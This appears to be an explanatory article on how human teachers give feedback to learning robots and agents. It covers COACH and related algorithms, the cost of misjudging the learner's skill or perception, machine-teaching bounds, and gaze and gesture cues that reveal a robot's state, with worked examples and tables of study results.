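The table contains three strategies that professional animal trainers use. One is diminishing returns, in which the trainer gradually stops praising a good action as the learner adopts it. The advantage of the best action falls from +10 to 0 because the average it is measured against rises until it equals that action's value. Once the learner behaves perfectly, no action has a positive advantage, so the teacher can stop praising without announcing that training is over.

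Differential feedback means giving stronger responses to bigger changes. The teacher subtracts the same average from the value of every action in a row, so the scores of any two actions differ by exactly as much as their values do. A beginner therefore gets +5 for the middle action and +10 for the best one, which is the behaviour most worth learning.

The middle column shows praise for an improvement followed by criticism of the same action. The middle action earns +5 when the learner nearly always does worse and −5 when it nearly always does better, and the sign changes when the learner takes the best action half the time. MacGlashan and colleagues value this strategy because it gives the learner a direction to move in at every stage. If there were thousands of possible actions, a teacher who praised only the best one might wait a long time to see it.

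### COACH puts the teacher in the critic's place

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, builds on a standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms with two components. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how much better or worse each step went than expected, which on average equals the advantage. If people's feedback already resembles the advantage, the software doesn't need a critic. COACH changes the policy's parameters θ by

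Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where f is the teacher's feedback and α is a small step size. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more likely. Positive feedback moves them that way, negative feedback moves them the opposite way, and silence leaves them alone. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the fact that the learner takes some actions more often than others and so updates them more often.

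To credit earlier actions, the software keeps a running total called an eligibility trace. At each step it shrinks the old trace e by a factor λ and adds the newest term:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a), then θ ← θ + α · f · e.

On the TurtleBot, the software allowed about 0.2 seconds for the trainer's reaction time and kept two traces. For a press worth +1 or −1, λ was 0.95, so an action one second further back received about a fifth of the credit. For a press worth +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action a minute back still received 83%.

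With the slow trace, the trainer could reward a long sequence of actions at once. The trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and gave a single reward of +4 when the robot arrived. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. COACH learned this and four other behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed to learn the two that combined earlier lessons. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked and chose strategies suited to it.

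### When praise makes TAMER forget

The team also set up a case in which praising a behaviour caused TAMER to abandon it. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball, and to drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay with a rapid burst of rewards, then to drive forward. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward.

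TAMER treats each reward as an example of the score it should predict. Suppose the burst had raised the predicted approval for staying to 5, and the prediction for driving forward was 3. A single reward of 1 would then lower the prediction for staying. If TAMER moved the prediction 60% of the way from 5 to 1, it would drop to 2.6, and driving forward would become the higher-scoring option. Giving no reward would leave the prediction at 5, because TAMER ignores silence. In COACH, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely.

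A teacher who gradually cuts back on praise will therefore cause trouble for TAMER. MacGlashan and colleagues found that other teaching styles cause trouble for other algorithms. They replaced the person with three simulated teachers on a grid of 40 tiles and ran each combination of teacher and algorithm 99 times.

| Simulated teacher's feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points only for reaching the goal or a forbidden tile | Best | Could fail | Poor, but reasonable with an eligibility trace |
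| Praise for every correct move | Fell into positive reward cycles | Best | Nearly as good |
| The exact advantage of each move | 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

No algorithm was best with all three teachers. Real teachers also differ. Zhang and colleagues report that some mostly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others mostly punish. They add that a teacher's style can depend on the instructions they were given and on whether they have trained pets.

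COACH's win in the last row also depended on the simulated teacher calculating its feedback from the learner's actual policy. The teacher therefore never misjudged what the learner usually did, an advantage no person has.

### A missing discount and its repair

COACH can go wrong even with a perfectly consistent teacher because its update leaves out the discount factor γ, as Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) point out in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. In their five-state example, going left earns 4 points and then 10 more, while going right earns 10 points immediately. The left route is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. With γ at 0.5, the left route is worth 9 and the right route 10, but COACH goes left because it behaves as if γ were 1, which would make the left route worth 14.

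COACH can settle on a poor policy when the teacher scores each move by its immediate reward. Shah and colleagues find that this can also happen when the teacher gives 1 for every move that matches the intended behaviour and 0 for every other. In their abstract they extend the criticism to advantage feedback, but in the body of the paper they accept that COACH should still converge with it. An advantage already includes discounted future rewards, and the advantages of later actions average to zero, so they don't distort the credit given to earlier ones.

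Their repaired version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the attempt began. With γ at 0.9, feedback on the eleventh step counts for 35% as much as feedback on the first. E-COACH also stops shrinking the eligibility trace, so the discount alone determines how much later feedback matters. Shah and colleagues proved that this version converges under all three kinds of feedback, although a complicated policy may converge to one that is better than similar policies but not the best overall.

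The proof for advantage feedback assumes the teacher supplies the exact advantage under the learner's current policy. E-COACH corrects how the algorithm treats time, but a teacher who misjudges the learner's policy still gives the wrong advantages.

### The cost of misjudging the learner

Suppose the learner with the three actions is a beginner that takes the worst action 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. On one attempt it takes the middle action, whose true advantage is 4.25, or roughly +5. A teacher who knows the learner is a beginner gives +5, while one who thinks it is an expert sees a lapse and gives −5. If the policy stores one preference number for each action and α is 0.1, a single COACH update has these effects.

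| | Before | After +5 | After −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the worst action | 90% | 81.6% | 94.5% |
| Chance of the middle action | 5% | 11.4% | 2.1% |
| Chance of the best action | 5% | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| Average points | 0.75 | 1.27 | 0.45 |

Both teachers know that the actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. They disagree only about how skilled the learner is, but the second teacher's feedback makes the learner worse. A teacher who makes the opposite mistake, and thinks an expert is a beginner, will praise the expert's lapses.

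This harm can disappear over many attempts, because subtracting the same number from every action's score does not change COACH's average update. The teacher who mistakes the beginner for an expert would score the three actions −10, −5 and 0. The true advantages are −0.75, +4.25 and +9.25, so each score is too low by 9.25. The learner usually takes the worst action, and the −10 it receives pushes it towards the other two. On average, this exactly offsets the mistaken criticism of the middle action.

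The errors cancel only if the teacher scores every action and is wrong by the same amount each time. A teacher who comments only on the middle action steers the learner towards the worst one. If the teacher uses buttons, and −10 and −5 both become a single press of "bad", the feedback doesn't show that the middle action is better than the worst.

### Estimating a policy by watching it

Teachers can't see the learner's policy directly, so they have to estimate it from the learner's actions. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the learner and on how long the teacher watches.

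The virtual dog was easy to judge because it always started on the same tile and kept repeating three routine routes. A learner that varies its behaviour is harder to judge. Suppose it takes the best of the three actions 60% of the time and the worst 40%, and the teacher has seen it make the choice three times. There is a 35% chance that the teacher saw the worst action at least twice and concludes that the learner usually gets it wrong. If the learner takes the best action 90% of the time, the chance of that mistake is under 3%. In a task with thousands of situations, the teacher may never have seen the learner in the current one and has to guess from its behaviour elsewhere.

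Deliberate exploration can also confuse trainers, because a random experiment looks the same as a bad habit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem in Deep COACH, a version of COACH that uses a neural network to learn from screen images. The theory behind its updates calls for the learner to choose actions at random according to its probabilities, but the researchers had it always take the most probable action because they found that random choices made the learner too hard for a trainer to interpret.

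The change made the learner's preferences easier to see but hid how strong they were. A learner that favours an action by 51% to 49% now looks the same as one that favours it by 99% to 1%. Deep COACH also deliberately keeps the probabilities close together, so that a few feedback signals can change the most probable action. The original COACH sometimes favoured one action so strongly that no amount of feedback could change its choice. Arumugam and colleagues wanted trainers to see their feedback take effect, because they expected people to give up on a learner that didn't respond.

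The researchers tested Deep COACH in Minecraft, where it learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edges of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals. Most of the early signals were criticism, and the trainers gave less feedback as the learner improved. However, the trainers were two of the researchers, and they slowed the game down to give themselves time to react.

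A teacher's understanding of the learner can also go out of date. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots and compares when each robot learned with when its teacher could see it learning. A robot may update continuously, but the teacher notices only when its behaviour has visibly changed. If the robot learns in a single batch after the session, the teacher sees no progress while teaching and tends to give redundant demonstrations. Teachers in some studies also adapted their teaching to robots that only appeared to be learning. The 20 studies came from the reference list of one earlier paper and differed in much more than the timing of learning, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

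Batch learning is especially awkward for policy-dependent feedback. If an overnight update turns the beginner into an expert, the right response to the middle action changes from +5 to −5 before the teacher has seen the robot do anything new.

Reusing old feedback can cause the same mistake. Deep COACH stores each signal with the actions that led up to it and reuses it many times, even though the policy has since changed. To compensate, it multiplies each stored action's contribution by the action's current probability divided by its probability at the time. If the learner took the middle action 30% of the time when the teacher praised it and takes it 10% of the time now, the old praise counts for a third as much. But it still counts as praise, even if the learner has improved so much that the teacher would now object to that action. Late in training, Deep COACH sometimes lapsed and cut across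 the middle of the room. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this to a few updates from stored experience, and the learner nearly always recovered after a few more updates.

*Policy-Labeled Preference Learning* (2025) addresses a related error in learning from comparisons. Software that ignores which policy produced each clip can misidentify the better behaviour. The paper's method labels every clip with its policy and accounts for how far that policy falls short of the best one. The software can add this label because, unlike the person comparing the clips, it has access to the policy.

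## What a teacher cannot teach without knowing the learner

A teacher who mistakes a beginner for an expert may punish an improvement. Watching longer would usually correct that mistake, because skill shows in behaviour. Other parts of the learner's state, such as what it perceives and which rule it follows, can stay hidden even when it does everything right.

### Two robots and a red mug

Suppose a café owner wants two robots to fetch the red mug. All week the shelf has held one red mug and several blue glasses, and both robots have picked the mug every time. Robot A has learned to take mugs, and robot B has learned to take red things. Tomorrow the owner will add blue mugs and red glasses, which the robots should leave alone, and there is time for one more lesson before then.

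| Next lesson | Robot A (takes mugs) | Robot B (takes red things) |
|---|---|---|
| "Not this one", about a blue mug | Would have taken it, and learns that colour matters | Would have left it anyway, and learns nothing |
| "Not this one", about a red glass | Would have left it anyway, and learns nothing | Would have taken it, and learns that shape matters |

After the lesson about the blue mug, A follows the right rule and B still fetches red glasses. The lesson about the red glass has the opposite result. Either robot would have made every pick the owner has watched, so the owner has no grounds for choosing between the lessons.

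The same reasoning applies to any two learners that need different lessons but have behaved identically in everything the teacher has seen. Any fixed rule that chooses the next lesson from those observations will give both learners the same lesson, which is wrong for at least one of them. Choosing at random doesn't fix this. A teacher who gives the blue-mug lesson with probability p corrects A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, so one of the robots has at most an even chance of getting the lesson it needs.

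The argument fails if the teacher can watch the robots in a situation where they behave differently, if one lesson suits both, or if there is time for more lessons.

Learners like these two robots exist. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set each network's starting weights and training mazes. A trained agent took about four steps to reach the goal, compared with 96 for random movement. The researchers then replaced the yellow line with a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents went for the line, and others for the gem.

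Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace most of this apparent split between shape and colour to colour alone. A screen makes yellow by mixing red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line from either colour. The researchers think the agents that relied on green went for the green line and those that relied on red went for the gem. A teacher who saw only the first test would probably have concluded that some agents had learned the shape, and would have planned the wrong lesson. The colour explanation is still incomplete, because an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and a red line.

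Liu and Wu (2026), in *Teaching the Harness*, measured how much knowing the learner helps a teacher, using a language model in place of a human teacher. Claude-Sonnet-5 wrote short instructions for another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had to complete tasks such as restocking an inventory in a limited number of steps. The student succeeded in 75.0% of tasks without instructions, 81.0% when the teacher worked from failed attempts alone, and 86.5% when the teacher also kept a profile of the student and tested its guesses about why the student failed. The student's weights never changed, so this was not reinforcement learning, but the teacher faced the same problem as the café owner. A failed restocking task could mean that the student had misread the request, overlooked an item or run out of steps, and each cause called for different instructions.

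The profile made the most difference with a smaller student, Qwen3-8B. Its teacher varied the size of the inventory and found that the student could handle two items but failed with five or more, which suggested that it was hitting the step limit. The teacher then wrote instructions to look up all the stock in one query, and success on inventory tasks rose from 8% to 92%. A teacher with no profile told the student to check items one by one, and success fell to zero.

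### When the learner cannot see what matters

Robots A and B could both see colour and shape, but *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies learners that can't perceive everything the reward depends on. In its model, the true reward for a state s is a weighted sum of features, w* · φ(s), where the weight vector w* has length 1. The learner perceives only Aφ(s), where the matrix A has one row for each thing the learner can detect.

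Let μ(π) list how much of each feature a policy π collects on average, with later amounts discounted. The learner imitates its teacher by finding a policy whose totals look the same to it, so that Aμ(π_L) = Aμ(π_T). The teaching risk measures how much reward can depend on differences the learner can't detect:

ρ = max w* · v, over all v with Av = 0 and |v| ≤ 1.

Each v is a change in the features that makes no difference to what the learner perceives. If the learner matches the demonstrations perfectly as far as it can tell, the gap in true reward is at most

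|w* · μ(π_T) − w* · μ(π_L)| ≤ ρ · |μ(π_T) − μ(π_L)|.

If the match is only accurate to within ε, the limit becomes ε/σ + ρD, where D is the greatest distance between the totals of any two policies and σ is the smallest factor by which A scales the differences that the learner can detect.

Suppose a robot clears cups from a table. Each cup delivered adds 0.6 to the reward and each knock against the furniture subtracts 0.8, so w* = (0.6, −0.8). The robot can count cups but can't detect knocks, which makes A = (1, 0). The changes it can't detect are those that affect only the knocks, so ρ is 0.8.

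| | Cups | Knocks | What the robot perceives | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's demonstration | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Careful policy | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Careless policy | 10 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

From the robot's point of view, both policies match a flawless demonstration. The careless one loses 4 points, which equals the limit of 0.8 × 5. Repeating the demonstration doesn't help, because the robot perceives ten cups every time. When the teacher carries each cup slowly around the chairs, the robot perceives only the slowness, so the teacher's care may even look like a mistake. Haug and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, the truly best policy looks suboptimal to the learner under every reward it can represent.

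The remedy is to teach the missing feature, which can mean installing a sensor on a robot or pointing out something a person had overlooked. A contact sensor adds the row (0, 1) to A. Every change is then detectable, ρ falls to zero, and the same demonstration of ten cups and no knocks rules out the careless policy. But a robot doesn't need to perceive everything. If knocks did no harm, w* would be (1, 0) and the risk would be zero even without the sensor.

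If the teacher can't add a feature, a lower-reward demonstration may be safer. Haug and colleagues describe five cells in a row with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy goes right and then moves back and forth between the last two cells, averaging 0.75 per step. Its mirror image on the left looks identical to the learner and averages −0.75. If the teacher instead moves between the middle cell and the one to its right, the average drops to 0.25, but the mirror image averages only −0.25.

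The teaching risk describes the worst case, and learners in the researchers' simulations often did well even when it was high. To calculate it, the teacher has to know what the learner can't perceive. For example, an owner who wrongly assumes that the robot notices knocks would see no reason to buy the sensor to detect them.

### How many examples an unknown learner needs

The café owner could at least have listed the two rules the robots might be using. In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) ask how many examples a teacher needs when the learner could be using any of many kinds of rule.

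Teaching can be very quick when the teacher knows what kind of rule the learner uses. If the learner sorts cups by height, the teacher needs only two examples, the shortest cup that counts as tall and the tallest one that doesn't.

Now suppose the learner sorts by one of three measurements, and the teacher doesn't know which. There are six cups. The good ones measure (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), and the bad ones have the same numbers with minus signs. The correct cut-off is zero on every measurement. A learner that uses the first measurement needs to see only (1, 2, 3) and (−1, −2, −3), the two cups closest to its cut-off.

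If the teacher leaves out (2, 1, 3), a learner that uses the second measurement will have seen good cups only at 2 and 3. It may put its cut-off at 1.5 and reject the missing cup. Leaving out any other cup could mislead one of the learners in the same way, so the teacher has to show all six. With k measurements, a teacher needs 2 examples if they know which measurement the learner uses, and all 2k if they don't.

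Quizzing the learner between lessons reduces the number of lessons. In Dasgupta and colleagues' method, every item starts with the same small weight and a randomly chosen threshold. The learner classifies all the items, and the teacher doubles the weights of those it got wrong until they add up to at least 1. An item becomes a lesson when its weight passes its threshold, so the learner's repeated mistakes are the most likely to become lessons. The average number of lessons is at most

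(1 + t log₂ 2m)(ln N + ln 1/δ),

where m is the number of items, N is the number of rules the learner might hold, and t is the number of examples that a teacher who knew the learner would need. δ is the chance that the method fails to finish on schedule.

With 5,000 measurements in the same pattern as the cups, there are 10,000 items. The items take at most six different values on any one measurement, so the learner has at most seven cut-offs that sort them differently. If δ is 5%, the limit is about 146 lessons instead of 10,000. With 50 measurements and 100 items, the limit is about 80 lessons, so quizzing saves much less.

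Quizzes also take time. With 10,000 items, the learner may have to classify the whole collection nearly 30 times. This is easy for software but impractical for someone holding up cups in front of a camera, and the researchers recommend the method for teaching machines rather than people. They also prove that a teacher who knows nothing about the learner must test or teach every item, since the learner might be wrong about only that item.

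If the learner can report that it is unsure, a single pass is enough. The teacher tests each item once and teaches it only if the rules the learner still considers possible disagree about it.

The quiz method often works well in practice. On one artificial set of 4,000 points, 19 lessons brought a learner to within one percentage point of the accuracy it reached with the full set. On a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, this took 4,445 lessons.

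### Demonstrating for what the robot believes

A teacher may also need to know what the learner already believes about the goal. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model teaching as a game in which a person knows the reward function and a robot doesn't. Both receive the same reward, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot to learn. They prove that the pair can act optimally with policies that depend only on the state of the environment and the robot's current belief about the reward.

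In one example, a person makes two items and then a robot makes a larger batch. The items are paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. The robot doesn't know this, and it assumes that the person simply makes whichever item is worth more.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
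|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

An expert working alone would make two staples. When the robot is watching, the person does better by making one of each item, which gives up 0.02 but shows the robot that the two are worth almost the same. Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, below 51/92 (about 0.55). An expert working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

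Now suppose the robot already knows that θ is 0.49. It will make 50 of each whatever the person does, so the person should make two staples and gain an extra 0.02. The person's preferences and task are the same as before, but the best demonstration has changed because the robot's belief has. Someone who doesn't know whether the robot already knows θ should make one of each, because that loses only 0.02 if it does, whereas making two staples loses 4.08 if it doesn't.

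Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid. The expert path went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A path designed to teach also visited a second good area. Across 500 sets of reward weights, demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the reward and a better policy than expert demonstrations did.

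No people took part in these simulations. The teacher's job is also easier in the game than it would be in a kitchen, because both players start from the same known belief and see each other's actions, so the person can work out what the robot believes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a 2018 survey, suggests that people may find it easier to perform a complicated robot task well than to teach it optimally, because to teach it they must also think about how the robot learns.

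The robot can misread the teacher too. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how image-labelling software learns from corrections, warns that a learner that expects deliberate teaching can lose the benefit of that expectation if its teacher behaves differently. For example, a robot that sees a person make one paperclip and one staple may conclude that the person values them about equally, when the person had run out of staple wire.

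### Teaching without knowing

The café owner can tell the two robots apart with one test. When the shelf holds a blue mug and a red glass but no red mug, A takes the mug and B takes the glass, so the owner learns which lesson each needs. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to a teacher and learner that represent the world with different features. The teacher gives the learner "exams" to estimate what it has learned, and the paper proves that the learner can then learn faster than it would through ordinary training.

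Watching how the learner responds to a lesson can work as well as a test. Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Learner-aware Teaching*, simulated learners that avoided certain squares on a grid, some of them close to the most valuable objects. A teacher who ignored this restriction kept demonstrating the route to those objects, and one learner taught this way earned an average reward of 0.01. When the teacher knew about the restriction and directed the learner to objects it would approach, it earned 7.20. The researchers note that a teacher who doesn't know the learner's restrictions and gets no feedback from it can generally do no better than teach as if there were none. In a related experiment, teachers who didn't know the restrictions at first but saw the learner's new behaviour after each round soon did almost as well as a fully informed one. These teachers could measure the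 learner's average behaviour exactly, which a person can't.

Tests help only if the teacher thinks of the right ones. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to find a white line and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A teacher with that agent would have had little reason to test that pair.

Watching the learner doesn't always speed up teaching, either. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (2018) considers learners that keep only the rules consistent with every example so far. If the learner picks among those rules at random, or by a fixed order of preference, seeing its current choice doesn't make teaching faster. Seeing that choice does help when the learner's next rule depends on its current one, for example if it moves to a similar rule each time and the teacher has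 to lead it step by step.

The owner could also skip the test and give both lessons, which corrects either robot but takes one extra lesson. There is a good general strategy for teaching rules of this kind, which require certain features and ignore the others. Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, asked 24 people to teach a robot called Simon that a "house" is a pink triangle on top of a square. Each pair of shapes had six features, three of which mattered. Five examples are enough: a house, a second house with all three irrelevant features changed, and three near misses that each change one relevant feature.

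People rarely taught this way unprompted. Almost all started with a house, but only two gave a second house that differed in every irrelevant feature. About a third of their negative examples were as informative as possible, and most people stopped before Simon had narrowed its options to a single rule. They also used test questions to find out what Simon knew. In a second experiment, with a simulated Simon, people taught much faster once the researchers explained the strategy.

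Some signals are safe to give to either robot. "Not this one" is true of the blue mug whichever robot hears it, so at worst the lesson is wasted. A learner that keeps every rule consistent with its labels will never discard the right rule because of a true label. Praise that depends on the learner's current skill is riskier, because a wrong guess about the learner can reverse the signal. Answering the learner's own questions is also safe, because the learner picks them based on what it doesn't know. Haug and colleagues point out that telling the learner the true reward function would reduce the teaching risk to zero, regardless of what the learner could perceive before. They assume this is impossible, though, and a robot that can't detect knocks couldn't apply the rule anyway.

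### Strict limits and extra costs

The two-learner argument is a strict limit only while the teacher can't test the learner or give more lessons. A teacher can easily swap cups on a shelf to see how a robot responds, but can't safely start a kitchen fire for the same purpose. If two robots differ only in situations that are too dangerous to test, the teacher has to cover both possibilities in advance.

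Some obstacles remain even if the teacher has unlimited time. If the reward depends on something a robot can't perceive, no number of demonstrations can guarantee a good policy. The robot may happen to act carefully, but it needs a new sensor or another way of receiving the missing feature to do so reliably. A learner may also be unable to represent the right rule, as when it can sort cups only by height but the correct rule is based on colour. Cicalese, Filho and colleagues (2020) study this case in *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour*. Teaching can then reach only the best approximation of the rule. In both cases, knowing the learner helps the teacher only to recognise that something in the learner has to change.

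Most other kinds of ignorance just make teaching slower. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) measures the effect of a teacher's out-of-date beliefs about the learner. In its setting, the teacher gives the learner pairs of examples and says which is better, and each pair eliminates some of the rules the learner might adopt. Suppose a teacher believes that 16 equally likely rules remain, but a colleague has already reduced them to 4. The teacher's beliefs are out of date by log₂(16/4) = 2 bits. If the teacher then gives a lesson that eliminates the same 12 rules, the teacher expects it to provide 2 bits of information, but it teaches the learner nothing.

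In simulations, teachers with perfect knowledge of the learner needed about 0.8 rounds per feature to reach a fixed standard. Four teachers who took turns without knowing what the others had taught needed about 1.1. When the learner chose the questions itself, it needed about 1.6, because it didn't know the answers in advance and could expect at most 1 bit from each. For 20 features, that comes to 16, 22 and 32 rounds, so the four teachers needed about six more rounds than teachers with perfect knowledge, but about ten fewer than the learner choosing its own questions.

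*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (2020) finds, for one specific task and type of learner, that misjudging how fast the learner learns is far riskier than misjudging where it starts. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose each lesson moves a learner 10% of the remaining distance to its goal, but the teacher believes it is 30%. After ten lessons, the teacher thinks the learner is 97% of the way there, but it is only 65% of the way. If the rate really is 30% and the teacher knows this, but thinks the learner started 40% of the way along instead of at zero, the teacher's estimate after ten lessons is off by only about one percentage point. The suggested remedy is to decide when to stop by measuring the learner's actual progress.

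A false description of the learner can also be worse than none. Liu and Wu gave their teacher a deliberately wrong profile, which described the student either as a top model for which step limits hardly mattered or as a tiny one that needed help with everything. The teacher saw the student's real attempts, but the profile stayed fixed. The software kept a new lesson only if it raised the student's success on trial tasks, and none of the 48 lessons did. The student finished at 75.0% with one profile and 79.2% with the other, within the range it had reached without teaching. The trial tasks therefore kept out bad lessons even though the teacher was wrong about the student. Liu and Wu chose extreme profiles and ran each only twice, so smaller mistakes may do less damage.

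## Gaze, gestures and questions: how a learner shows its state while acting

If a café owner can't tell whether a robot has learned to take mugs or to take red things, the owner has to stop teaching and test it. Human pupils often make such a test unnecessary. When a child's hand hovers between two puzzle pieces, the teacher can see that the child is unsure which one fits. Designers have tried to give robots similar habits, so that a teacher can pick up part of the robot's state just by watching it act.

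### Looking before acting

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab programmed Sophie, the virtual cook, to look at its options before each action. Sophie found the actions with the highest estimated values, including any within a small margin of the best, and looked for one second at the object each would involve. If picking up the bowl was clearly the best option, Sophie looked at the bowl and acted. If actions involving the bowl, the tray and the flour were nearly tied, it looked at all three first, and the player could use the guidance control to point one out before it acted. The glances showed part of Sophie's policy (which actions it was considering), and the number of glances showed its uncertainty.

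More than 75 people played the game online. The researchers compared players who saw Sophie look around before acting with players who could give the same guidance but saw no gaze. The statistics imply that this comparison included about 53 players. Sophie never had more than five actions to choose from. With gaze, 48% of guidance came when three or more actions were nearly tied, compared with 36% without it. The share that came when three or fewer were nearly tied was 79% with gaze and 85% without. Both differences were significant on one-sided tests. By subtraction, the share with exactly three nearly tied actions was 27% with gaze and 21% without. The share with four or more was 21% with gaze and 15% without.

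| Nearly tied options when guidance arrived | Without gaze | With gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than three | 64% | 52% |
| Three | 21% | 27% |
| More than three | 15% | 21% |

Players therefore gave more of their help when Sophie was undecided. But gaze also changed how long Sophie waited. With four options, Sophie spent four seconds looking at them, while the version without gaze always paused for the same time. Players may have given some of the extra guidance only because they had longer to click.

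The experiment also doesn't show that gaze helped Sophie learn, because its results cover only the timing of guidance and don't compare how quickly Sophie learned to bake in the two groups. The thesis's abstract nevertheless links transparency to better learning, and *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes the earlier gaze research as having sped up learning.

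A second experiment from the same laboratory measured a practical benefit, although the robot learned names rather than learning from rewards. People taught the humanoid robot Leonardo the names of three coloured buttons and then had it switch them all on. With nine of the people, Leonardo followed their pointing with its eyes, glanced at a button before pressing it, and shrugged when it was confused. With another nine, it mostly stared straight ahead and showed what it knew only when asked.

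| Average | Expressive Leonardo | Impassive Leonardo |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 105 s | 176 s |
| Time in sessions with at most one error | 90 s | 82 s |
| Time in sessions with two or more errors | 112 s | 293 s |
| Requests to point at a button, as a check | 1.4 | 6.9 |

Leonardo's eyes mainly showed what it had perceived. Its software sometimes missed a pointing gesture, so a person might point at the blue button while Leonardo was still looking at the red one. People who noticed this pointed at the red button and named it instead. With the impassive robot, people didn't notice the wrong label until the robot pressed the wrong button. When little went wrong, the eye movements saved no time. The overall difference in time could have been due to chance (p = 0.082), and the large difference in error-prone sessions comes from comparing even smaller subsets of two groups of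 nine.

### Showing a guess while the teacher demonstrates

A learner usually does nothing while it watches a demonstration, so the teacher sees no sign of its state. Huang and colleagues had a robot use this time to guess the teacher's next move. When the teacher picks up an object to sort into one of several bins, the robot looks at the bin where it expects the object to go.

The robot has a belief b(θ), which gives a probability to each set of reward weights θ that the teacher might have in mind. For each action a, it averages the probability of that action over all these possibilities,

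P(a) = ∫ p(a | s, θ) b(θ) dθ,

and picks the action with the highest result. It then turns towards the corresponding bin at a speed of v_max · P(a), where v_max is its top speed. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that objects go in the nearest bin and a 30% chance that they go in the bin of the same shape. The teacher picks up a square that is lying next to the round bin. The robot turns to the round bin at 70% of its top speed. The direction of its gaze conveys its policy, and the speed conveys its uncertainty.

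Huang and colleagues first tested the idea online with 87 people and a virtual learner that moved towards the bin it thought was correct. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in the outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Each person taught the task once without seeing the learner's guesses and once while seeing them. The effect of seeing the guesses depended on what was wrong with the learner.

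| The learner | Effect of seeing its guesses | Final performance |
|---|---|---|
| Began by strongly favouring the nearest bin for everything | Teachers showed it more outer-ring objects | Better |
| Began with no favourite rule | Teachers judged its skill more accurately | No change |
| Could not represent shape | Teachers gave more examples, then realized it could not learn the rule | Worse |

The learner with the wrong favourite rule benefited because its mistaken guesses showed teachers what it needed to learn. The learner that could not represent shape also guessed wrongly, but its guesses didn't show why. Teachers kept demonstrating the shape rule to it longer than they had without feedback, although they ended with a more realistic view of what it had learned. Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice may have contributed to the gains. The researchers chose this order because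 people who saw the guesses first would have carried what they learned about the learner into the sessions without feedback.

The signal was harder to read on a real robot. Seventeen students taught the same task to a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, which turned its head towards the bin it expected. Nobody told them what the head movements meant. Nine worked out that the movements were related to the robot's beliefs about the sorting rule, and they taught it better when it used gaze. The other eight thought the robot was watching where each object came from or acknowledging the lesson, and gaze made no measurable difference to their teaching. Almost nobody noticed that the head moved at different speeds, which conveyed the robot's uncertainty.

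### A robot whose requests people misread

Simon, the robot that learned from arrangements of coloured shapes, used gestures to ask for particular examples. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz had people teach it symbols such as a "snowman", a small circle on top of a large one. After each example, Simon listed the rules that best fitted everything it had seen and looked for a new arrangement that split those rules most evenly. If four rules remain and two of them classify an arrangement as a snowman, either answer from the teacher eliminates two.

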